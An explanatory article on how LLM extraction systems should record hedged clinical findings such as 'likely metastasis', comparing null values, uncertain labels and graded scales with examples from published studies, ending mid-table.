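# Missing values for hedged clinical findings as a safety default in LLM data extraction

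## Hedged wording in clinical reports and the fields built from it

Clinical data extraction converts the free text of medical reports into database fields. Hospitals, disease registries and researchers depend on it because clinicians record much of what they conclude about patients in sentences, which a database cannot count or sort. Trained staff have long done this work by hand, but large language models (LLMs) can do it faster. In a study at the University Hospital Basel, human coders took about two minutes per cancer imaging report, while five LLMs took between 11 and 63 seconds (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026, *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*).

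Clinicians often hedge, using words or phrases that weaken their commitment to a finding, such as "likely", "possible" or "cannot exclude". In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) found that 2,066 of the 14,049 findings in 1,473 chest X-ray reports, or about 15%, were tentative. The most common hedge was "or" (373 times), followed by "likely" (239) and "may" (215).

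A database field for a finding often allows only yes or no, so the designers of an extraction system must decide what it should record when a radiologist writes "likely metastasis". It can record yes, no, a third value meaning uncertain, or a null, which marks the field as having no recorded answer and is distinct from "no". Some people consider null the safe default for hedged findings because they think an empty field does less harm than a wrong one.

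### From report to record

An extraction system sends the LLM the report, a schema and a prompt. The schema lists the fields, defines each one and sets the values it may take. The prompt contains the written instructions for the model. The LLM returns a record in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values that other programs can read. Software then checks the record against the schema before it enters the database. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, ran such a check on records extracted from US hospital discharge summaries and excluded every record that failed.

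The prompt contains much of the policy. *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for a London study of prostate cancer imaging, includes its full prompt. The model must return null for any field that the text does not state, and false only where the text explicitly records absence. It must also quote the supporting text for every non-null value. A later step changes the value to null if the source does not contain that exact quotation. Under the field definitions, a recorded diagnosis makes "diabetes" true, but the model may not infer diabetes from glucose-lowering drugs.

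None of the seven rules in that prompt covers hedged wording. If a clinic letter reads "his father probably had prostate cancer", the model has to decide whether that counts as a recorded family history.

Take an invented CT report of three sentences:

> Likely liver metastasis. Possible rib fracture. No pleural effusion.

A metastasis is a tumour that has spread from a cancer elsewhere in the body, and a pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs. Suppose the schema has a field for each of these findings and a fourth for an adrenal nodule, a lump in one of the glands above the kidneys. The report does not mention the adrenal glands at all. The record then depends on what the designers chose for hedged findings:

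| Field | Wording in the report | Hedge becomes yes | Hedge becomes no | Hedge becomes uncertain | Hedge becomes null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver metastasis | "Likely" | yes | no | uncertain | null |
| Rib fracture | "Possible" | yes | no | uncertain | null |
| Pleural effusion | "No" | no | no | no | no |
| Adrenal nodule | not mentioned | null | null | null | null |

In JSON, the record under the last option is:

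`{"liver_metastasis": null, "rib_fracture": null, "pleural_effusion": "no", "adrenal_nodule": null}`

Three of the four fields are now empty, so a suspected cancer looks the same in the record as an organ the radiologist never mentioned. Recording "no" is worse in one respect, because it gives the suspected metastasis the same value as the effusion the radiologist excluded. Recording "yes" erases the doubt. Recording "uncertain" preserves it but gives "likely" and "possible" the same value, although most readers would take "likely" as stronger. Designers can also mix the options, for instance by recording "likely" as yes and "possible" as no.

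Published systems differ in which answers they allow. For X-rays of the arm and hand, *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* describes JSON templates in which GPT-4o marked each finding true, false or uncertain, using uncertain for hedged findings. The chest X-ray dataset CheXpert had already used an uncertain label since 2019. *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, a study of brain scans, used only "yes" and "no/not mentioned", so the effusion and the adrenal nodule in the invented report would have received the same answer.

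A Stanford study of lung disease clinic notes, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2026), allowed only yes or no answers and specified how to label difficult cases. Interstitial lung disease "of uncertain etiology" counted as yes, because the doubt is about the cause, not the disease. A note that mentioned neither the disease nor anything suggesting it counted as no.

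### History: assertion detection before language models

Researchers in clinical language processing worked on this problem before LLMs, under the name assertion detection. The task is to decide whether a text describes a finding as present, absent, uncertain, hypothetical or belonging to someone other than the patient.

NegEx, an early and influential method, handled only negation. It looked for a trigger term such as "no" or "denies" within five words before or after a finding. A list of pseudo-triggers kept it from treating "no increase" as a negation. Words such as "but" ended the span a trigger applied to, so in "denies headache but complains of dizziness" NegEx marked only the headache as negated. According to *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, 84.5% of the findings that NegEx marked as negated in discharge summaries were actually negated, and it caught 82.4% of all negated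 findings. In pathology reports, the first figure ranged from 19% to 84%, depending on the section of the report.

*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to identify whether a condition was recent, historical or hypothetical, and whether it belonged to the patient or to someone else. It also let a trigger apply to everything up to the end of the sentence. On 90 emergency department reports containing 1,620 conditions, ConText scored 97% on both measures for negation.

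The scheme gave every condition the default value "affirmed", and only a negation trigger could change that. It had no value for doubt, so "likely liver metastasis" would have stayed "affirmed". A later implementation in the software package ClarityNLP has a third value, "possible".

Shared tasks, in which many teams try their systems on the same annotated records, made the categories finer. The US programme i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) ran the best-known series. *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus* lists the four classes used in the 2008 i2b2 challenge on obesity and related diseases as present, absent, questionable and unmentioned. Under that scheme, the liver and rib findings are questionable, the effusion is absent and the adrenal nodule is unmentioned.

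*Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* lists 394 training reports and 477 test reports for the 2010 i2b2/VA task, which was run with the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The task had six classes: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical and not associated with the patient. "Possible" covered any problem the patient may have where the text expresses uncertainty, so "likely" and "possible" findings got the same label. The task dropped the "unmentioned" class because its systems first found the problems in a text and then classified each one, so a problem that nobody wrote down never reached the classifier. An LLM that fills a schema starts with a list of fields and needs an answer for each, including those the report doesn't mention.

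The old test sets are still in use. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of clinical tests for LLMs, includes the 2010 task. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025), from the software vendor John Snow Labs, gives near-perfect results on the same test reports for most classes and slightly weaker ones for "possible" and "hypothetical". Some work also still uses rules. For scans without a biopsy, lesion count or suspicion score, Huang and colleagues use a method of the NegEx family to find explicitly negative reports. The method does not label a report negative if it contains a phrase such as "cannot exclude" or "probable malignancy".

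### Three reasons for an empty field

A null in a finished database can arise in three ways. The report may not mention the finding, as with the adrenal nodule. The clinician may have mentioned it but hedged, as with the liver. Or the model may have been unable to interpret the report because of a garbled scan, an unfamiliar abbreviation or contradictory sentences.

Many schemas do not record why a field has no usable value. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Extraction of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Features*, missing and indeterminate values both became "N/A". Murin's label "not documented" is meant for notes that do not address a feature, but his prompts also tell the model to use it liberally for very short or heavily redacted notes, where the problem is legibility. *Who labels best?*, a study of CT reports on blood clots in the lung, separates these cases more clearly.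 A rule-based program tagged a field "missing" when the report lacked the information and "invalid" when the information was there but did not fit the permitted values. Only the invalid fields went to an LLM for a second attempt.

A finding that a report doesn't mention may still be present. Rabaey and colleagues point out that a radiologist who writes "congestive heart failure" may not mention the enlarged heart that usually accompanies it. Without a mention of it, a reader cannot be sure whether the heart was of normal size or the radiologist was being brief.

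Even the distinction between a finding that isn't mentioned and an explicit "no" is hard to extract consistently. Murin ran three differently worded prompts for one schema over 6,500 discharge summaries, using a small OpenAI model, and compared the answers. He counted 24,523 disagreements on the yes/no/not-documented fields. In 68.6% of them, one prompt produced "no" and another "not documented". Disagreements between "yes" and "no" made up 1.9%. No human labelled the notes, so these figures measure consistency, not correctness, but they suggest that the wording of the prompt affects whether a model answers "no" or "not documented".

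The second and third reasons for a null are easy to confuse because people call both "uncertainty". Report uncertainty is doubt that the clinician expressed in the report, while model uncertainty is uncertainty in the model's interpretation of the report. Either can occur without the other. "Likely liver metastasis" expresses a clinician's doubt, but the phrase is clear, so a model can interpret it with near certainty. A surgeon who writes "mets LN 3/12" has no doubt that three of twelve lymph nodes contained cancer, but a model may be unable to interpret the note.

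Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, make the same distinction between a model's internal confidence and the doubt already present in a clinical text, and they test how models handle that doubt. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash directly to sort 500 phrases into five levels of certainty, and it chose the right level for 78.4% of them. It was very good at recognising clear denials and weakest at recognising "possible", which it had to separate from neighbouring levels such as "probable".

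When three LLMs summarised or rewrote whole documents without special instructions, the results were much worse. Of the findings kept in the new text, 38% to 45% lost their hedge altogether and read as definite statements. Du and colleagues suspect that the models can recognise hedges but do not prioritise keeping them. These percentages may not apply to filling fields, which is a different task from free-text rewriting.

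Some systems return null whenever the model's confidence in its answer falls below a threshold. This rule addresses only the model's uncertainty, not uncertainty expressed in the report. If the model extracts "likely metastasis" as yes with high confidence, the answer passes the threshold. A system needs a separate instruction about the report's wording to leave the fields for hedged findings empty.

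### Errors and the two reference standards

To call an extracted value wrong, one needs something to check it against, a reference standard. Given one, the usual terms follow. A false positive is a finding recorded as present when the reference has it as not present. A false negative is a finding that is present in the reference but that the system did not record as present. True positives and true negatives are the matching correct cases. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the four counts:

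- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly present findings that the system recorded as present.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of truly absent findings that it did not record as present.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of recorded findings that are truly present.

Accuracy can hide large differences in the kinds of errors models make. In the Basel study, the reference contained 193 metastases and 2,441 sites without one, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been 92.7% accurate. Two models, gpt-oss:120b and llama3.3:70b, had similar accuracies of 97.6% and 95.7%, but their positive predictive values (PPVs) were 90.6% and 64.6%. The published rates imply that gpt-oss:120b missed roughly 48 of the 193 metastases and recorded about 15 that were not in the reference, while llama3.3:70b missed about 16 and recorded nearly 100 that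 were not in the reference. Errors by both the models and the human coders were concentrated in the lungs and lymph nodes. Passweg and colleagues attributed the human errors to the more ambiguous language radiologists use for those sites.

All of this depends on which of two kinds of reference is used. A report-based reference records what the report states, usually as judged by human readers. In Basel, two coders read each report and a senior oncologist settled their disagreements. A patient-based reference records what the patient turned out to have, as shown by a biopsy, an operation or later scans. Huang and colleagues use both. They check the LLM's extracted values against manual review of the text, but count a patient as having significant prostate cancer only if a tissue sample shows it.

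Suppose a system records the liver finding in the invented report as "yes", and a biopsy two weeks later confirms a metastasis. The "yes" is a true positive when scored against the patient-based reference, but it is still an error when scored against the report's wording, because the radiologist wrote only "likely". The model had no access to the biopsy and happened to be right about the patient. Dropping "likely" in the same way would produce a false positive for the next patient whose "likely metastasis" proves to be a harmless cyst. Similarly, recording "possible rib fracture" as "no" misstates the report even if the rib is intact.

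Some report-based references, however, do not preserve the hedge. The Basel coders had to record each site as present or absent, so they assigned every "likely" in those reports to one or the other before any model was scored. Physicians also sometimes read hedges as assertions. *ClinicalBench* (2026) checked 189 mentions in hospital records and found 20 errors by an automatic classifier. In 11 of them, the classifier had marked a finding as possible because of nearby words like "likely" or "concerning for", but the physicians judged it present. Whether "yes" is an error for "likely metastasis" therefore depends on whether the reference has a separate category for doubt.

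Ambiguity also makes the reference less reliable. Senior oncologists in Basel reviewed the 64 metastasis items on which gpt-oss:120b differed from the reference, without knowing which answer came from which source. They upheld the reference in 48 and overturned it in 16. Huang and colleagues allow for this by classifying every discrepancy as extraction error, annotator error or source ambiguity, and they don't count source ambiguity against the model.

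### Scoring a null

The formulas above have no obvious place for a null, which is neither yes nor no. Under the definition of a false negative given here, a null counts as a miss when the finding is present, because the system did not record it as present. Many evaluations instead exclude nulls from scoring.

How an evaluation counts nulls can change the sensitivity it reports. Suppose 100 patients have biopsy-proven liver metastases. In 70 of them, the report states the metastasis outright and the system records yes. In the other 30, the radiologist hedged and the system returns null. Sensitivity is 70% if nulls count as misses and 100% (70 out of 70) if they are excluded. The PPV is the same either way, since a null is never a claim that the finding is present. Excluding nulls can therefore make a system that leaves difficult fields empty look nearly perfect, so a sensitivity figure means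 little unless the share of empty fields is reported with it.

A US project on long COVID in children used software that sorted symptoms in clinical notes into seven assertion classes, which the researchers needed to reduce to present or absent. *A natural language processing pipeline for identifying pediatric long COVID symptoms* describes two methods they tried. The first counted everything other than "present" as absent, and the second discarded everything that was neither "present" nor "absent". The second method gave much higher accuracy, but it removed 2,090 symptom mentions, half of the total. Clinical experts who reviewed the removed mentions had marked 829 of them as present, which the first method had turned into false negatives and the second left out of the accuracy calculation.

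## The case for leaving the field empty

Suppose an extraction system records the "likely liver metastasis" in the invented CT report as yes. The radiologist's doubt disappears from the record. A researcher who later selects every patient with a liver metastasis will get this patient along with others whose radiologists had no doubt. If the lesion turns out to be a harmless cyst, the researcher can't pick out the wrong yes because it looks like every other yes in the column, and a wrong no would be just as hard to find.

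If a report describes liver metastases only as "likely", recording a null avoids entering a wrong answer in the database. Supporters of null also expect that anyone who needs to know about the patient's liver will see the empty field and check the report. The database will lack some real metastases as a result. Supporters accept this because people can see that a value is missing and fill it in, but they can't correct a wrong value unless they notice the error.

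Hedged findings are common enough that how they are recorded matters. In *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis*, Jo, Park and Sim (2026) classified 288,076 CT reports on patients who had had cancer surgery at a hospital in Seoul. They used BERT models, which are older, smaller language models, and gave hedged reports a separate label. The system labelled 26,376 reports positive for metastasis and 19,922 uncertain. If the uncertain reports had been recorded as positive, about 43% of the positive reports would have been hedged. These labels are the system's predictions, but they matched a clinician's labels 95% of the time on a sample of 300 reports.

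LLMs sometimes turn hedged findings into definite values when they extract data. *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions* describes a system that looked for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) in hospital notes. Almost all its errors were false positives, and the models frequently treated suspected conditions as confirmed. In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, which used synthetic breast cancer reports, the best model produced only 21 false positives in 864 cases, but those typically came from vague wording.

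The weakest part of the argument is the expectation that people will go back to the report. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, built an extraction tool called Libretto with seven cancer research teams. The researchers knew that the notes were often inconsistent or incomplete, but they had no way to record that uncertainty or to ask the LLM for it. They liked being able to jump from an extracted value to the passage behind it, which one said "makes it easy to verify". A bare null has no such passage, and it looks the same as the null for the unmentioned adrenal nodule, so a reviewer looking for hedged findings would have to reopen the report for every empty field.

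### Building the rule

A null rule that works has four parts: a field that accepts null, an instruction that names the hedges, a quotation to support each value, and code that checks the quotation. *CONTEXT-PCa*, the London prostate cancer protocol by Huang and colleagues, has all of these except the instruction about hedges. In its schema every field accepts null and has a partner field for the evidence. Adapted to the liver finding, with hedges added, the entry might read:

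```
"liver_metastasis": {
  "enum": ["yes", "no", null],
  "rule": "yes if the report states a liver metastasis
           without a hedge; no if it rules one out;
           null if it hedges or does not mention one.
           Hedges include likely, probable, possible,
           suspected, may represent, cannot exclude."
},
"liver_metastasis_evidence": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
```

Naming the hedges matters because a model could take "return null if uncertain" to mean its own uncertainty rather than the radiologist's. Designers can start with Rabaey and colleagues' published vocabulary of 42 common hedging phrases from chest X-ray reports. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* describes an instruction that gave GPT-4o examples such as "possibly" and "suspected", with German translations because the reports were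 in German. That instruction mapped the phrases to "uncertain", but it could map them to null instead.

Even with a list, a model can mistake other words for hedges. The LLM that Rabaey and colleagues used to collect hedging phrases sometimes picked out words about a finding's severity or onset instead of its certainty, and the team had to filter those out.

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the quotation check on an invented clinic letter. The letter says that a man has type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure, has no history of cardiovascular disease and stopped smoking in 2009. In the example output, the model records his diabetes as true and quotes "type 2 diabetes". It also records chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition, as true and quotes "long-standing COPD". The code searches the letter for that phrase, ignoring capitalization and spacing, and finds no match,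 so it changes the value to null and flags the case.

This check catches invented quotations but not lost hedges. If a model answers yes for the liver and quotes "Likely liver metastasis", the quotation is in the report, so the yes is kept. The model could also quote just "liver metastasis", which matches too but omits the hedge. To enforce a null rule, the code would have to find the whole sentence around the quotation, search it for hedges that apply to the finding, and replace the yes with null if it found one.

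### What null means in *CONTEXT-PCa*

For most fields in the protocol, null means that the text doesn't mention the subject. For a few, it can also mean that the text is too vague to use. The model must return null for alcohol if a letter describes a patient's drinking without giving a quantity, and for the lesion count if a radiologist refers to several lesions together without saying how many there are. Like a null rule for hedged findings, these instructions leave a field empty to avoid a guess, but they cover missing detail rather than doubt about whether a finding is present.

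The protocol does turn hedges into missing values, but it does so in the keyword software that looks for explicitly negative reports among scans without a biopsy. A hedge such as "cannot exclude" stops the software from labelling the scan negative. Only a tissue sample can make a case positive, so the case gets no label and drops out of the study. Huang and colleagues' reason is that a biopsy, not a rule, should decide equivocal cases.

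That is close to what supporters of null want, but the software never labels a scan positive, so leaving out the hedged reports can only prevent a false no. A null rule for the liver field would also have to prevent a false yes.

A null extracted from the clinic letters does little harm in this study because the team's planned prediction model multiplies each clinical variable's contribution by 1 if the value is recorded and by 0 if it is missing. A patient with no recorded variables therefore gets the same prediction as the scan alone would give. The protocol doesn't yet report how accurate the extraction is, but the team plans to compare the LLM's values with those of two human annotators for at least 200 patients.

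### Invented values and missed values

Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, explicitly rank the two kinds of error. They used LLMs to extract pressure measurements from 1,342 Portuguese reports on the heart's arteries. Cardiologists use these measurements, which show how much a narrowing restricts blood flow, to decide whether to widen the artery. Each report had ten fields, and 86.4% of all the fields were properly empty because nobody had taken that measurement.

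In their view, "incorrectly introducing a value that is not present in the report is worse" than missing one that is. When no model was clearly best overall, they therefore gave more weight to PPV than to sensitivity. They state this as a judgement about clinical importance and do not quantify the harm from either error.

The ranking concerns absent values, not hedges. A pressure reading that nobody took has no basis in the report, whereas "likely liver metastasis" gives some basis for recording yes. Recording yes overstates the radiologist's conclusion but doesn't invent it. Someone could consistently hold that an invented reading is worse than a missed one and that a missed metastasis is worse than an overstated one. Which error is worse depends on the harm each would do in a particular use.

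Morgado and colleagues also tested a source check, which a null rule could use in its code. The check searched the report for the extracted number and discarded the number if it wasn't there. It made little difference with most models, and PPV sometimes fell slightly because of typing errors in the reports. For example, a cardiologist had typed "089", which the LLM correctly read as 0.89, and the check discarded the correct value.

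The check helped much more when the output was poor. In one set-up, software forced the model to follow the template as it wrote each piece of its answer. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and no worked examples in the prompt, PPV was only 65.7%. The check raised PPV to 85.8% but lowered sensitivity from 80.3% to 73.9%. Checking a quotation, as Huang and colleagues do, should avoid the problem with typing errors, because the model can quote "089" as written and still record 0.89. This check would still fail if the model corrected the quotation.

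### Published prompts that come close

LLM prompts that map "likely" or "possible" findings to null are hard to find. The closest example is *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Extraction of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Features*, a study of reports on bulges in the body's main artery. It labelled missing and indeterminate values "N/A". The model could give that answer for an aneurysm's size, but it had to answer yes or no on whether the patient had one, even for a "possible aneurysm".

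*CDEG* (2026), a paper on LLM agents that work towards a diagnosis over many steps, includes a prompt that forbids recording uncertain findings as current positive evidence. A supporter of null would agree with this rule, but the prompt has the model label such findings "uncertain" rather than leave the field empty.

The prompts Murin used on hospital discharge summaries offer no answer that fits a hedged finding. "Yes" requires text that affirms the finding, "no" requires an explicit denial, and "not documented" is for notes that don't address it. One prompt tells the model to look for relevant text first and allows "not documented" only if it finds none. A model that finds "likely acute kidney injury" therefore has to choose between "yes" and "no", although neither fits.

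Murin handles doubt better in the reason-for-admission field. If doctors admit a patient with chest pain and never find the cause, the model must choose the tag for chest pain, not the one for the heart attack they suspected. This avoids a false diagnosis and still records something true, which a null would not.

Nobody appears to have directly compared telling a model to leave the field empty for a hedged finding with telling it to record yes, no or uncertain. The case for leaving the field empty therefore rests on indirect evidence, and the most detailed comes from a study of rewriting.

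### How often models keep a hedge

*Possible or Definite?*, by Du and colleagues, is a benchmark of 1,200 clinical documents, 200 from each of six types: three sections of hospital discharge summaries, two sections of radiology reports, and full pathology reports. A rule-based program searched the documents for phrases that express certainty or doubt and paired each one with the finding it applied to. In "possible pneumonia", it would pair "possible" with "pneumonia". The team didn't use an LLM for this step because they wanted to avoid testing LLMs against another LLM's labels. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 pairs and judged 82% to be correct.

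The program found 9,184 pairs, which Du and colleagues sorted into five levels:

| Level | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "may represent" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear" | 467 |
| Mentioned only as something to check | "rule out" | 706 |

They then gave the documents to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote a short handover summary for another clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. It wrote both with a plain prompt and with a guarded one, which included instructions to add nothing and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. The ranges below cover the three models, and the last two columns count only findings that stayed in the text.

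| Task and prompt | Findings that stayed in the text | Kept the original level | Became definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, plain prompt | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary, guarded prompt | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Patient version, plain prompt | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, guarded prompt | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

The models made the opposite error, making a finding sound less certain than the original, in only 1% to 2% of cases. If they were simply unreliable at reading hedges, we might expect errors in both directions, so this looks like a bias towards definite statements. It supports the worry that a system without a rule for hedges will tend to fill in "yes" for hedged findings.

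The guarded prompt helped in every comparison, which is a reason to put the hedges in the instructions. But even in the best result, more than a third of the remaining findings were at a different level from the original, so a designer who wants hedged fields empty would be unwise to rely on the prompt alone.

These percentages may not apply to databases. A model writing a summary can choose which findings to mention and how to phrase them, but filling in a form requires answering a set question about each one. The form might make hedges easier to keep, because the prompt can define how to record them, or easier to lose, if the only choices are yes and no. The three models also all date from 2025, two of them are smaller, cheaper models, and much stronger ones have come out since. Finally, about 35% of the pairs are plain denials with no hedge to lose, and the published rewriting results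 don't separate them out.

Even taken at face value, the results don't show that null is better than an "uncertain" label. Both depend on the model detecting the hedge and acting on it. A model that drops "likely" when told to keep it may also answer "yes" when told to return null.

### One rule for all hedges?

Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly about single phrases. Its overall accuracy was 78.4%, but its performance varied widely between levels of certainty. On F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity into one number out of 100, the model scored 94.6 for clear denials, 72.2 for "probable" findings and 67.0 for "possible" ones. The last two scores rose to 82.7 and 76.2 when the model saw two to five phrases together, perhaps because it could compare them.

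Recording both "probable" and "possible" as null seems better than recording "probable" as yes and "possible" as no. Every confusion between the two terms produces a wrong value under the yes/no rule, but doesn't change the recorded value when both are null.

People also find it hard to distinguish levels of certainty. Du and colleagues put "suspicious for" and "concerning for" under probable in their main list of example phrases, but their full list puts both under possible and includes the word "possible" itself at two levels. Some of the model's apparent mistakes may therefore reflect unclear labels.

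However, a single null rule also depends on the model separating "liver metastasis" from "likely liver metastasis". The 78.4% doesn't show how well the model does that, because none of the benchmark's five levels is for findings that a report states outright as present. The boundary also isn't always obvious. Du and colleagues count "consistent with" as a hedge, so a null rule built on their list would leave the field empty for "findings consistent with metastasis", even though the radiologist may well have meant it as a diagnosis.

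The model also doesn't have to judge how strong each hedge is. If it returns the quotation, ordinary code can look up "likely" and "possible" in a table and treat them differently. The benchmark is a good reason not to ask an LLM to grade hedges, but it is weak evidence for treating all hedges alike.

### The information in "likely"

The first objection to null is that it discards the information in "likely." A radiologist who writes "likely metastasis" thinks a metastasis more probable than not, and an oncologist would want to follow that up. A bare null erases this hedge, which is the same complaint that supporters of null make about definite values.

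They can reply that the system should store the quotation beside the null:

```
{"liver_metastasis": null,
 "liver_metastasis_evidence": "Likely liver metastasis",
 "adrenal_nodule": null,
 "adrenal_nodule_evidence": null}
```

The hedged finding and the unmentioned one now look different. A reviewer can list every null that has a quotation and read a few words for each, without reopening all the reports. If researchers later decide that "likely" should count as yes in a particular study, they can recode the stored quotations without running the LLM again. The schema by Huang and colleagues would need a small change, since it requires quotations only for values that aren't null.

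This reply answers most of the objection, but it also brings null close to the rival approach of recording the uncertainty itself. *ReportQA* (2026), a method for evaluating radiology reports, uses a Chinese-language prompt for this. The model records whether a finding is present or absent, then whether the radiologist considered it definite, probable or possible, and copies the exact words. This keeps everything that a null with a quotation keeps and is easier to count.

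Leaving the field empty has an advantage when an analyst uses only the first column. The *ReportQA* scheme requires recording "possible rib fracture" as present, with a certainty of "possible", so this analyst will count a fracture. If the record instead contains a null with a quotation, the analyst will find a gap. The advantage holds only if the analyst treats that gap as missing data and not as "no fracture".

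## The case for recording the uncertainty itself

Some designers treat the word "likely" as part of the result and give hedged findings a value of their own.

The main argument for recording "uncertain" as its own value is that an analyst can later turn it into yes, no or null with one line of code, and can choose differently for each study. Recovering the uncertainty from those values would require reopening the reports. A designer who doesn't know what later users will need therefore loses least by keeping the hedge separate.

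There are three common ways to do it. The simplest is a single extra value, "uncertain". A graded scale has several, such as "probable" and "possible", or a probability. The last option keeps the null but adds a reason code, a second field that explains why the first is empty. The invented CT report would produce these records:

| Field | Wording | Uncertain label | Graded scale | Null with reason code |
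|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver metastasis | "Likely" | uncertain | probable | null (hedged) |
| Rib fracture | "Possible" | uncertain | possible | null (hedged) |
| Pleural effusion | "No" | no | no | no |
| Adrenal nodule | not mentioned | null | null | null (not mentioned) |

The uncertain label and the reason code hold the same information, but they fail differently when an analyst reads only the main field. Software built for yes-or-no values may stop with an error at "uncertain", which at least alerts someone. It will probably accept a null without an error.

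A graded scale takes more work. Rabaey and colleagues built one by ranking the phrases in their hedging vocabulary. Four LLMs read pairs of sentences with the finding masked and chose the one that expressed more certainty. TrueSkill, a rating algorithm from competitive gaming, turned 34,440 of these choices into a score for each phrase. The team then scored each hedged finding by its whole sentence, because context matters: "probably pneumonia given patient history" is not quite the same as "probably pneumonia". A formula converted each score μ into a probability:

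p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(μ − μ₀)))

Here μ₀ is the score that corresponds to a probability of 50%, and α sets how steeply the probability rises with the score. Two radiologists fixed both constants by assigning probabilities to sentences containing the lowest-ranked phrase, "less likely", and the highest-ranked, "most likely". The probabilities therefore depend on two people's judgment, although the ranking of the phrases is based on thousands of comparisons.

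### CheXpert and its five policies

The best-known test of an uncertain label predates LLM extraction. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients with labels for 14 observations. A rule-based program read the summary section of each report and marked each observation positive, negative or uncertain, or left it blank if the report didn't mention it. The program checked for hedges before negations, because otherwise "exclude" in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would have triggered a negative label.

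For some findings, uncertain labels outnumbered positive ones. Consolidation, in which fluid or other material replaces the air in part of the lung, had 23,976 uncertain labels and 12,730 positive ones. Pneumonia had 15,658 uncertain labels and 4,576 positive ones. The uncertain label also covered some statements that weren't hedged. "Heart size is stable" counted as uncertain for an enlarged heart, although the radiologist expressed no doubt, because a heart whose size is stable can be normal or enlarged.

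The team wanted the labels for training a program to recognise findings in the X-rays themselves, so they had to decide what the program should learn from an uncertain one. They compared five policies:

- **Ignore:** leave uncertain labels out of the training.
- **Zeros:** treat them as negative.
- **Ones:** treat them as positive.
- **Self-trained:** train a classifier with the ignore policy, replace each uncertain label with that classifier's predicted probability, and train again.
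- **Multi-class:** teach the classifier "uncertain" as a third class.

Ignore is the counterpart of null. During training, the classifier gets a penalty for each wrong prediction, and the ignore policy removes the penalty wherever the label is uncertain:

L = −Σₒ 1{yₒ ≠ u} [yₒ log pₒ + (1 − yₒ) log(1 − pₒ)]

The sum runs over the observations o. The label yₒ is 1, 0 or u, and pₒ is the predicted probability that the observation is present. The factor 1{yₒ ≠ u} equals 1 for a definite label and 0 for an uncertain one. An X-ray with uncertain consolidation therefore still helps train the classifier on the other observations.

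Irvin and colleagues likened the ignore policy to deleting cases that have missing values, which can bias a model unless the values are missing completely at random. Later users can delete more than the original policy did. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) describes the policy as dropping every record with an uncertain label for any finding. An analyst who finds a null value has the same choice between skipping that field and dropping the whole patient.

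The team tested the classifiers on 200 studies whose images three radiologists had read. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every positive case above every negative one and 0.5 for one that guesses.

| Finding | Ignore | Zeros | Ones | Self-trained | Multi-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.818 | 0.811 | **0.858** | 0.833 | 0.821 |
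| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | **0.854** |
| Consolidation | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | **0.939** | 0.937 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.934 | 0.929 | **0.941** | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | **0.936** |

The best policy varied by finding, but the gap between best and worst was statistically significant only for atelectasis and cardiomegaly. The ignore policy was never the best, and it was the worst for cardiomegaly, probably because many of the uncertain cases were borderline, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", and a classifier that never trains on borderline cases will classify them poorly. For consolidation, though, the ignore policy was within 0.001 of the best.

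Radiologists in this dataset very often wrote "findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation", and the program marked both findings uncertain. When radiologists reviewed the images, they often decided that the atelectasis was there and the consolidation wasn't. In those cases, a rule that turned every hedge into yes, or every hedge into no, would have been wrong about one of the two findings. Because the dataset kept the uncertain label, the team could find this out and use a different policy for each finding.

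### How many hedges GPT-4o found

An "uncertain" label helps only if the extraction model uses it. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* tested GPT-4o on reports of clavicle, elbow and thumb X-rays from hospitals in Aachen and Cologne. The model marked 25 to 29 findings per report as true, false or uncertain. It got 98.1% to 99.0% of the labels right, depending on the body part and the hospital.

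It did much worse on the uncertain ones. The table shows how many reports contained an uncertain label according to a manual check, and how many of those GPT-4o detected:

| Body part | Aachen: manual check | Aachen: GPT-4o | Cologne: manual check | Cologne: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
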